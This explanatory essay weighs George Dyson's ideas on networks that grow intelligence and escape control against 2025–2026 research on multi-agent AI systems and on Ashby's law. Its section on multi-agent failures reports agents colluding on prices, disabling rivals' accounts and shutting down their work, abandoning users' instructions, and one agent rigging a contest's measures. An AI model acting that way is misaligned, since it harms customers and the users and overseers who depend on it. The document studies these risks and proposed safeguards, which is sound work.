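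For the other comparison, Bollen showed Flemish psychology students the 40 most frequent Dutch nouns on a screen and asked them to draw lines between the words they associated. If 10 out of 30 students connected two words, that association had a strength of 0.33. These strengths correlated strongly with the links in a network that had learned from users' choices. This is the best evidence that the method works, but it covers only 40 words.

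Bollen and Heylighen also used the trained network of 150 nouns in a demonstration, *Finding words through spreading activation*, in which visitors picked several words and the program found others related to all of them. Each chosen word passes activation along its links in proportion to their strength, and each linked word adds up the activation it receives. Suppose "paper" has links of strength 0.4 to "book" and 0.5 to "money", and "education" has a link of 0.4 to "book" and none to "money". Then "book" receives 0.8 and "money" only 0.5, so the program suggests "book". The real network did give "book" for this pair, and "government" for "control" and "society". Heylighen thought it played a television word-guessing game about as well as a person could with the same 150 words.

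But almost any participant could have guessed "book" from "paper" and "education", so this is hardly collective intelligence. The network mostly stored what its users already had in common. The instructions in Principia Cybernetica's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* encouraged this by asking people to avoid exotic or very personal associations.

A network could do more if it learned from people who knew different things. Bollen and Heylighen argued that the readers of a specialised page collectively know more about its subject than its author does, so their choices could lead to useful pages the author had never heard of. That would be collective intelligence in the full sense, but an experiment with common nouns could not test it.

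Applying the method to the whole Web also required changes to its protocols. A server could already identify the page a visitor had just left, but the transitivity rule also needed the page before that. A company that runs a large service can avoid this problem by collecting its users' choices on its own computers.

### Maps that change what they measure

Services of this kind gave Dyson new examples for his argument. In *The Third Law*, he describes a system that maps traffic in real time and lets drivers see the map in return for reporting their speed and location. The drivers use the map to choose their routes, so the map begins to direct the traffic it was recording. He calls the result a fully decentralised control system, with no controlling model except the traffic itself.

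His next example is a social network that begins at a small college. The builder could maintain a central database of who knows whom for one college, but the work would become overwhelming on any larger scale. It is easier to give everyone a simple program for updating their own connections. People then start to conduct their friendships through the network, and the record of their social life becomes a large part of that life.

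The third example is a search engine. Its builders collect books, emails and videos but can't define what it all means, so they invite people to ask questions and use the questions and answers to map how everything connects. Dyson thinks that such a system will begin to construct meaning as well as record it, and eventually control it. In his Edge essay *Childhood's End*, he goes further and declares that the search engine "is human knowledge" and that "No one is at the controls".

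Dyson does not measure any of these effects, but a simple model of the traffic case shows how they could arise. Suppose 1,000 drivers go to work each morning by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes when empty and Road B takes 16, and every 50 drivers on a road add one minute to its time. At first the drivers divide evenly, so Road A takes 20 minutes and Road B takes 26.

Now the drivers get a map that shows both times. Suppose that for every minute of difference, 20 drivers switch to the faster road the next morning. The difference is six minutes, so 120 drivers move to Road A. That makes Road A slower and Road B faster, so fewer drivers switch the morning after. If the drivers are more eager and 75 switch for every minute of difference, the result is quite different:

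| Morning | 20 switch per minute: Road A | 20 switch per minute: Road B | 75 switch per minute: Road A | 75 switch per minute: Road B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 drivers, 20 min | 500 drivers, 26 min | 500 drivers, 20 min | 500 drivers, 26 min |
| 2 | 620 drivers, 22.4 min | 380 drivers, 23.6 min | 950 drivers, 29 min | 50 drivers, 17 min |
| 3 | 644 drivers, 22.9 min | 356 drivers, 23.1 min | 50 drivers, 11 min | 950 drivers, 35 min |

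The cautious drivers settle at 650 on Road A and 350 on Road B, where both roads take 23 minutes and nobody has a reason to change. The eager drivers create a traffic jam that moves from one road to the other. Their average journey time rises from 23 minutes to 28.4 on the second morning and 33.8 on the third. The map is accurate in both cases, and nobody planned either result.

Even the stable result saves the drivers no time overall. Before anyone had the map, half of them took 20 minutes and half took 26, so the average journey was already 23 minutes. The map has only made the two roads equally slow. The best average, just under 22.8 minutes, needs 575 drivers on Road A and 425 on Road B. But Road B would then take three minutes longer than Road A, so drivers who followed the map would switch to Road A. Somebody would have to plan that division and persuade people to accept it.

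The example supports Dyson's claim that a map can control traffic without anyone choosing the outcome. But "No one is at the controls" is too strong, because whoever runs the map can decide what it shows and could, for example, recommend Road A to only 575 drivers.

### Is the network an analog computer?

Dyson believes that these systems have moved beyond digital computing. A digital computer works with separate values in separate steps, whereas an analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously. In his example, a person can find the middle of a road digitally, by measuring the width and dividing by two, which gives an answer to the nearest unit. The analog method is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half.

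Dyson also thinks that analog systems tolerate errors, whereas a digital program may fail if one bit is wrong. In his view, an analog system's complexity is in the pattern of its connections rather than in code. He thinks large networks treat streams of bits the way a vacuum tube treats electrons, where only the overall flow matters. A traffic map fits this description fairly well, since one false report among thousands hardly changes it. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) had already suggested that digital computers might come to think, but only by "growing up to become analog computers, first".

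In a 2019 discussion with scientists and engineers, which Edge published as *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson compared digital and analog computing to two kinds of infinity. Nobody can get from the counting numbers to the points on a line by counting further, and any piece of the line still contains infinitely many points. He argued that a digital machine similarly cannot gain the power of the continuum by growing larger, while even the smallest analog system has all of it.

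The computer designer Daniel Hillis replied that real signals contain noise, and that halving an analog signal doubles the noise relative to the signal. Analog systems generally deal with noise by filtering out certain frequencies, while digital systems allow only certain signal levels. Hillis regarded the choice between them as an engineering trick with no deep bearing on intelligence, although he agreed that engineers had relied too much on digital methods, which use a lot of power.

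Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist, added that limiting the fluctuations in an analog signal takes power, so nobody can have the perfectly continuous quantity that Dyson's comparison requires. Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, thought the mathematician Claude Shannon had settled the matter in the 1940s. Shannon showed that a noisy signal with limited power and bandwidth carries only a limited number of bits per second, and in this sense a real analog channel is effectively digital. The limit is *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal to noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

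The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that what matters is how a system is organised, not whether it is analog or digital. Hillis also pointed out that Dyson was mixing up separate ideas. "Analog" can mean continuous, or it can mean structured like the thing represented, as a map is. A further distinction is whether a system stores its program separately or has it built into its structure.

When Hillis suggested that Dyson was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete, Dyson conceded that he was "definitely making too much of it", but still argued that nature builds very intelligent systems without any digital programming. He also maintained that nobody can change a bit in an analog control system and get a different outcome, so people are fooling themselves if they think a program is in control.

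The critics were right about the physics, but Dyson's better point doesn't depend on it. Bollen and Heylighen's network ran on an ordinary digital computer. The connection between "mind" and "thought" was in the link strengths that visitors had built up, not in any line of its program. A system's behavior can therefore depend mostly on its users even if every part of it is digital.

The same experiment also counts against Dyson's claim about control. When Bollen and Heylighen added one small rule, the symmetry rule with its bonus of 0.3, hundreds of visitors took different paths and no longer ended up in a single cluster so easily. The programmers had not chosen the links, but they still had a great deal of control over how the network developed.

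### Intelligence or unintended influence

All three of Dyson's 2019 examples involve influence, which isn't enough to show intelligence. A new bridge also changes where people drive without being intelligent. The network and its users count as collectively intelligent only if they solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

The traffic map meets this condition in a small way. No driver can see both roads at once, but together the drivers can find out which is faster, much as the stations in Baran's network found good routes without a map. However, this solves only the problem of each driver's own route, and eager drivers make everyone's journey worse. The social network is a weaker case because Dyson describes how it changes friendships but names no problem it solves.

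The search engine is the strongest of the three. It can lead users to pages they have never heard of, and it may do so better by learning from what thousands of earlier users chose. No single user has that ability. But people wrote the pages, and engineers designed the method of ranking them. If users also prefer the top results, as Bollen and Heylighen expected of their participants, some of what the system learns only reflects its own earlier rankings. It would then influence what people believe without giving better answers.

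A further objection to Vinge's idea that a network might "wake up" is that intelligence is hard to produce even on purpose, so a network is very unlikely to acquire it by luck. This objection is weaker against Dyson's version, which doesn't need a sudden accident. Engineers can gradually add learning rules and better search methods, each for a practical reason, until the whole network can do things that nobody planned. But the more of its ability comes from those improvements, the more its intelligence will be a product of design.

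Dyson would not wait for proof. He told the 2019 meeting that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is clever enough to hide its intelligence. A network with no intelligence would pass too, so the test can't distinguish it from an intelligent one. A better test would give the network and its users a problem, such as dividing traffic between two roads, and measure whether they solve it better than the users could without the network.

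## Populations of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, over many steps towards a goal. Agents can message each other, trade and hand over parts of a task, which makes groups of them the closest thing so far to a test of Dyson's claim. People run each agent because it is useful to them by itself, so the agents exist before any larger system does, and nobody has to plan how millions of separately owned agents will combine. Experimenters can record every message in a group and put the same group in the same situation a hundred times, which they could never do with Web users.

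Companies built the models inside these agents, so the agents are already capable before they are connected. A group of them can show whether connecting capable parts produces abilities that nobody designed, but not whether intelligence can arise from unintelligent parts.

The number of agents is already large. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October for Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in August. The figure doesn't show how many of these agents are active or how often they interact, so evidence about groups of agents has to come from smaller settings.

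### General ability from narrower agents

Dyson wrote that economic principles were the only known way to evolve intelligent systems from unintelligent parts. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose something similar for parts that are already fairly intelligent. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any task people routinely can, may first appear as a group of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI and can test it before release.

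In their example, someone wants a financial report that no single agent can produce. Agent A asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures. A then combines the results into a report.

They expect groups like this mainly because the best model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore choose cheaper agents that are good enough, and demand supports many specialists. Each task can then go to whichever agent does it best, and agents can divide up a task that none of them can do alone.

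For this to amount to general intelligence, the agents' skills have to complement each other. Agents also need shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and a way to find out what other agents can do. They must also be cheap to deploy, because otherwise the network will stay sparse. The network doesn't need a central agent to assign the work, although a better one could make the shift to general intelligence sudden. People may also be part of the patchwork. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. In Dyson's network, by contrast, people supply most of the purposes.

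Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that forms without anyone intending it, because it might go unnoticed. A developer who assembles one deliberately can add safeguards. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev, treats an unplanned agent economy with open boundaries as the default.

Dyson also thought that the parts might fail to recognise the whole, but he offered no way to detect it. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a group that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and search the record of which agents deal with each other for stable, busy clusters.

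This is still a forecast, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is for a future network. One of its premises is also weakening. They argued that models' skills were patchy, partly because most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. As single models become more general, combining many of them adds less, apart from lowering cost.

### Rules for a market of agents

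Tomašev and colleagues propose to keep such a network safe by designing the market in which agents trade. They suggest ten kinds of rule:

| Rule | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Insulation | Separate the market from the open internet, with people checking payments, code and messages that leave it |
| Incentives | Reward safe conduct and charge agents for the harm they cause others |
| Transparency | Log decisions in a record that nobody can alter |
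| Circuit breakers | Slow or stop trading when activity jumps |
| Identity | Give each agent an unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner |
| Reputation | Take access, and a deposit, from agents that break trust |
| Smart contracts | Release payment only when the work meets the agreed terms |
| Roles | Limit each agent to the tools and data its registered role needs |
| Environmental safety | Filter out harmful instructions that attackers plant in web pages or databases |
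| Limits on runaway growth | Restrict contact between sub-markets, cap resources and allow an emergency halt |

A market might charge agents for the harm they cause to others. For example, if one agent fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant, searches become slower and less accurate for everyone else. The market would charge that agent a high fee, while an agent that adds something new and verifiable would pay little.

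The market is the first of four layers of defence. The others are minimum standards for each agent, monitoring by independent people and regulation from outside. If each layer missed one danger in ten, and their failures were independent, only one danger in 10,000 would get past all four (0.1⁴). But real failures may not be independent. For instance, Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a capable group could produce more activity than people can check, which would weaken both the market's human checks and the independent monitoring.

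The rules would work much like Barricelli's norms, since people would choose how agents interact and leave open what forms. Barricelli could change his norms whenever a parasite took over. A market that handles real business will be harder to adjust because its agents can affect the real world, but that ability is also why the market is worth having. Safety checks take time and money, so agents that run them may lose customers to agents that skip them, unless buyers will pay more for certified safety.

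### Intelligence that grows like a city

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow "like a city" among billions of people and many more agents. They reject the idea of a single AI that improves itself until it is almost godlike. Agüera y Arcas also worked on the experiments in which self-copying programs arose from random code.

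They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of the group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored this knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. Dyson made the same point about parts that do not recognise the whole.

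The newest evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from single models. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, fill it with debates between different points of view. Strengthening these debates made the models more accurate. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational, although nobody had trained them to debate.

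This kind of debate is a good example of undesigned behaviour but weak evidence about societies, because one network writes all the voices. They share the same knowledge and training, and none has an owner with separate interests. The finding suggests that argument is a good way to reason, but agents that belong to different people might still reason badly together.

Evans and colleagues also want people to design institutions for agents. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents, including AI systems that audit other AI systems. Such institutions are compatible with undesigned growth, just as a city can grow without an overall plan even though people plan its streets and laws. But they make the argument harder to test, because if a well-regulated society of agents turned out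 to be very intelligent, much of that intelligence could be due to the people who designed its rules.

### Moltbook

Evans and colleagues see an early glimpse of such a society in Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion forum for AI agents. It opened on 28 January 2026 with an invitation for people to watch. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), Matt Schlicht's agent, ClawdClawderberg, ostensibly wrote the site's code.

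The forum grew quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, an average of roughly 22 posts and 100 comments each. The two counts may not cover the same period, but they suggest that most registered agents did very little.

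*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found many of the statistical regularities that occur in human communities online, as well as some distinctive patterns. The regularities are hard to interpret because the models learned from huge amounts of human writing and may simply be reproducing human habits. Some regularities also require no social skill. In Bollen and Heylighen's network of nouns, popular words became more popular because links led visitors to them.

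It is unclear whether the agents were having conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook was a shallow imitation of human behaviour with little sustained exchange, or whether agents have a social life that looks very different from human conversation. The first explanation seems more likely, because it requires only that models write the sort of thing people write on forums.

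People had several ways to steer what happened on Moltbook. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents worked elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools, and could link their accounts to human operators. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others. FinallyOffline, a culture publication, ranked first, and its editor-in-chief ranked third. The second-ranked agent promoted a service for connecting agents, and some lower-ranked agents helped others launch digital tokens or collect tips. Much of the network's attention therefore passed through accounts that had something to promote, probably for a human owner.

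Some of the supposed agents may have been people. *Autoreflection* examines a popular paper from a related site and acknowledges that people posing as AIs could have written it. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database. The report's title calls the site "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that no human users were in the loop, but this describes how the site was meant to work. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise doubts about what its data can show.

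Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for Dyson's argument. Some of its patterns probably arose without a plan, but nobody can tell from the posts which ones came from the owners' instructions. An experimenter could run a similar forum with known instructions, remove the promoters and see which patterns remain. *Form Without Function* cites a Reuters report that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, which makes the original forum less suitable for this experiment.

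### Collusion, conflict and miscoordination

Experiments in which the agents' instructions are known avoid this problem. Many study failures, which Hammond and colleagues had classified in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises their three main types. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms others, for instance in a market.

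Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in security between agents. Emergent agency is closest to Dyson's thesis because it concerns abilities or goals that a group has but none of its members have.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes examples of all three types of failure. Anthropic tested only Claude models, which it develops.

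The test of collusion was a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for each item and share 100 customers at a price of 14. Each sells 25 items and makes a profit of 100. If one cuts its price to 13, it gets all the customers and makes 300, until the others follow. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10.

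The agents avoided this. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. They formed a coalition against the customers, much as Ann and Ben do against Cal in von Neumann's game. Nobody told them to collude, though they were told to make money. Their collusion is also a small case of collective intelligence, since no seller can keep the price up alone.

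To study conflict, Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. They soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose, so they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down the others' work. Most runs with the oldest models ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce.

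In several of those runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The losers then gave way, even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions. This is the best example in these tests of a convention, a rule that a group creates for itself and then follows. One agent, however, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

Agents can also behave alike without any convention. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They ran on the same model and started at the same time, so the matching names probably came from shared habits rather than an agreement. Such similarity can be harmful. When agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, they all tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of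 their 2.4 million requests.

Similarity among agents also undermines voting as a way to make a reliable system from unreliable parts, because voting depends on the parts making independent errors. If three copies of a model always make the same mistakes, a majority vote is wrong as often as one copy alone.

In the most direct test of collective intelligence, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to choose correctly were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had failed to combine what their members knew.

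*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that groups of agents fell into conformity and something like collusion without being told to, and that safeguards on each agent did not prevent this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes cases outside planned experiments on groups in which agents coordinated although nobody had asked them to, and argues that a group can be unsafe even if each of its members is safe.

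These results support Dyson on one point, because behaviour that nobody designed arises easily when agents interact. But much of this behaviour made the group less capable than its members could have been.

### Teams that people organise

Groups of agents do better when people give them a common goal and a way to share work. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich follows the AI Village as an observer. The Village began with four agents, which each had a computer and shared a goal and a group chat. In August Anthropic reported a larger test, in which 45 agents received identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 software projects and a forum to discuss them. No one assigned the agents specialities, but they built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

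Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code. The group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models work with, or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The separate agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the separate agents' assigned sections, and in code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Most of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common.

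In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if someone writes out every step in a language such as Lean. Dozens of AI agents wrote out the steps in 11 days, producing 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

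The agents failed several times at first because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory of two of the platform's creators, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could check the tree for what still needed proving, work on one piece and leave the result for others to use. The agents followed a known version of Wiles's proof, and a researcher occasionally told them which part to do next.

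A second attempt used much less supervision. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to 1,000 agents without Prove2Me and without a researcher to steer them. The agents claimed tasks and exchanged notes through an ordinary shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, producing a third as much output as the first attempt and a proof one-seventh as long.

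Even so, people had organised this team in advance. They supplied the final theorem, 59 milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. They also made one agent the leader and the other 999 its helpers. The team also had a newer model, a head start and far more members, so its faster time is not a fair measure of what the agents gained from working without supervision.

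The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which identifies the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and produced a new result in group theory. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint that people gave the agents at the start.

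These projects show that a group of agents can do far more than one agent in the same time. The clearest gain is in speed and scale, since a single agent might have written either proof given enough time. The strongest known groups were also organised on purpose. The 1,000 agents in the second Fermat project all ran on the same model, so they needed a shared goal and a way to divide it, but not the complementary skills that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

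The proofs fit Dyson's idea that complex things form most easily from parts that already work. Once Lean has checked a theorem, any agent can build on it without checking it again. Being able to check each part may matter more than having a leader. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, whether the group organised itself, had assigned roles or had a chief executive. The older models often wrote conflicting code, and most of the newer ones avoided this by rarely working on the same files. The agents had no equivalent of Lean for checking whether their game was fun.

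## Control and responsibility when nobody designed the whole

Dyson came to worry more about control than about intelligence, writing in his 2019 essay *The Third Law* that the emergence of intelligence gets people's attention, but that they should worry about "the emergence of control". His later book *Analogia* goes further, describing a new epoch that began so gradually that almost no one noticed, and that left people "still in the loop but no longer in control" (quoted in Lapham's Quarterly's *The World in Time*, 2021).

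"Control" can mean at least five things:

- Understanding a system means being able to explain why it behaves as it does.
- Predicting it means knowing what it will do next.
- Steering it means moving it towards a chosen result.
- Stopping it means bringing it to a halt at a bearable cost.
- Answering for it means owing other people an explanation or compensation for what it does.

Understanding, prediction, control and responsibility often don't all go together. Astronomers understand eclipses and can predict them to the second, but can't control them. A rider steers a horse without understanding its brain. Parents may have to pay for a window their child broke, even if they never expected it to happen.

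A system that nobody designed as a whole has no plan to explain it and no designer to answer for it, but people may still be able to steer or stop it. For example, engineers could end the ARPANET failure of 1980 by making machines on the network ignore the bad updates, even without knowing what had damaged those updates.

Dyson tends to treat predicting a system, being able to change it and being responsible for it as one thing. He describes how SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s, led to Sabre, the first system for booking airline seats in real time. Sabre began as a map of the available seats, and in his account it came to control where and when airliners would fly. Airline managers could probably predict the pattern of flights less well than before, but they could still change it, for example by dropping a route that the bookings favoured. A stranded passenger also still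 knew which company to complain to.

### The three laws

Dyson's case that people can't control an intelligent system rests on three laws:

1. An effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Dyson calls this Ashby's law, after W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.
2. A complex system is its own simplest description, so any attempt to describe its behaviour formally makes matters more complicated. Dyson credits this law to von Neumann.
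3. Any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

A regulator for an intelligent system would have to be as complex as that system. By the third law, nobody could understand either one, so adding an overseer only gives people another system they don't understand.

Dyson points out that people can build a thing without understanding it. He sees this as a loophole in the third law, which may seem reassuring because it suggests that nobody will build an intelligent machine until someone understands intelligence. He thinks no supervision by programmers or ethical advisers can close the loophole, and he concludes that provably good AI is a myth and that people's relationship with true AI will always be a matter of "faith, not proof".

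The loophole is real, because people can build and use things they don't understand. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and engineers now train neural networks whose billions of numbers nobody wrote by hand. But the laws are much weaker than Dyson's wording suggests.

### Two responses to four disturbances

Ashby's own term was requisite variety. A regulator can hold a system steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances. In terms of information, the law is:

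H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H measures variety in bits. Four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits of variety, two have 1 bit and a certainty has none. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes it is trying to keep steady. K is buffering, the variety the system absorbs without a response. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known, and it is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits this term to Aulin and says that Ashby's version left it implicit.

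Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at 12, 14, 16 or 18 °C, each equally likely. The heater can only be off or add 4 degrees.

| Unheated room | Heater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | on | 16 °C |
| 14 °C | on | 18 °C |
| 16 °C | off | 16 °C |
| 18 °C | off | 18 °C |

The disturbances have 2 bits of variety and the responses have 1, so the outcomes must have at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and no rule for using this heater can hold the room at a single temperature. A heater that could add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees would have 2 bits of variety and could keep the room at 18 °C in all four kinds of weather.

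Knowledge matters as well as the number of responses. If the two-setting heater came on at random, H(R|D) would be 1 bit, and the outcomes would have at least 2 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits, no better than with the heater off. Thick walls could act as a buffer, leaving the unheated room at 14 °C in the two colder kinds of weather and at 18 °C in the two milder ones. K would then be 1 bit, and the simple heater could keep the room at exactly 18 °C.

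Dyson's version of the law leaves out buffering. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn reject a similar version, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. It can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet this is normally enough to cope with a complicated environment.

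Dyson's version also leaves out the choice of outcome. If the people in the room are comfortable anywhere from 16 to 18 °C, the simple heater is enough. It only has to distinguish cold weather from mild weather, which takes 1 bit, and it has 1 bit of responses. The wind, the clouds and the rest of the weather's complexity matter only if they change the outcome somebody cares about. The law therefore compares a regulator with the disturbances that affect a chosen outcome, not with the whole system.

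A theorem by Conant and Ashby holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and they conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. This doesn't necessarily bring back Dyson's version, because a model can leave out almost everything, as the heater's two-state model of the weather does.

Some kinds of control over a network are much easier than others. An operator who wants only to keep total traffic below a limit needs a count of the traffic and a way to slow it down. Someone who wants every AI agent on the network to behave well in all circumstances needs a far greater variety of responses, and may never have enough.

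Dyson had earlier drawn a more useful lesson from Ashby. In *CODE*, Dyson and Brockman discussed how software grows, and Dyson said that nobody could engineer anything as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, and that programmers had to build it from separate parts they already knew worked. If that is right, people can also build a regulator by joining tested parts until it has the variety it needs.

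### How much understanding is enough?

Von Neumann only suspected that the simplest complete description of a complex system is the system itself. Ashby thought that anyone studying a very large system has to give up on a complete description anyway. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he recommends partial knowledge that is complete within itself and sufficient for the investigator's "ultimate practical purpose". An engineer who tried to account for every atom in a bridge would never finish, so engineers treat girders as the units. A child can learn to ride a bicycle knowing only that pressing the pedals turns the wheels.

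Ashby also argued that a very large system has no single behaviour independent of the observer. One economist may follow thousands of prices, while another sees only an economy that alternates between boom and slump. Both descriptions can be true, and which is better depends on its purpose. Dyson's law about descriptions therefore rules out much less than he suggests. It may be impossible to write a short account of everything a network would do, but it could be quite easy to write one of whether it will overload tomorrow.

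The two halves of the third law are one claim, since "whatever we can understand is not intelligent" means the same as "whatever is intelligent we can't understand". A short program can play perfect noughts and crosses by searching every possible continuation, and any programmer can understand it. Dyson could reply that this isn't real intelligence. But if people stop calling a machine intelligent whenever they work out how it operates, the law is true by definition and we learn nothing about machines from it.

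Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, is a better test. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI described neurons in an image-recognition model that each respond most to curves at a particular angle. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to understand one at a time. Researchers at Anthropic therefore looked for patterns of activity spread over many neurons, and in 2024 they reported that many such patterns in a Claude model matched a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the bridge pattern, the bridge kept coming up in the model's answers, so they understood the model well enough to steer it in at least one way.

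These results count against the third law if it means that intelligent systems can't be understood at all, because the models plainly behave intelligently and parts of them make sense. The law could still be right about complete understanding, since someone can know which concepts some patterns stand for without knowing what the whole model will do with them.

A network of agents adds another level. Ashby held that if people knew every part completely, and how the parts were connected, they could predict the whole, with no emergent properties left. Surprises come from knowing too little about the parts. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but mixing them produces a solid. Someone who knew only that both were gases would probably have predicted another gas. Similarly, knowing that two agents each passed a safety test alone is not enough to predict how they will behave together.

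### Faith, proof and testing

Dyson uses "faith" in two ways. In the 2019 essay it describes how people will have to relate to an AI that nobody can prove good. In a meeting discussion later published by Edge, he used it mainly to mean belief that AI already exists. He described a Scottish mathematician's proof, using von Neumann's game theory, that if God exists, the payoff is higher when God stays hidden. Dyson concluded that faith in AI was better than proof. Another participant, Caroline Jones, asked whether he meant that people should trust AI to organise itself kindly. He said he did not, and that he was "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener", the mathematician who warned in 1949 about control systems that people could not control.

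Dyson does not ask anyone to trust these systems. But he offers a choice between faith and proof and leaves out evidence, which people rely on for most things. Doctors have prescribed many drugs that trials showed to be effective before anyone knew how they worked. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be only about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower than 1 in 1,000.

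Proof can also show, more modestly, that some actions are impossible for an agent. Nobody can prove that an agent will always spend money wisely, but if its account holds 50 euros and the bank allows no overdraft, the agent can't spend 51. The proof is about the account, so it holds however complicated the agent is.

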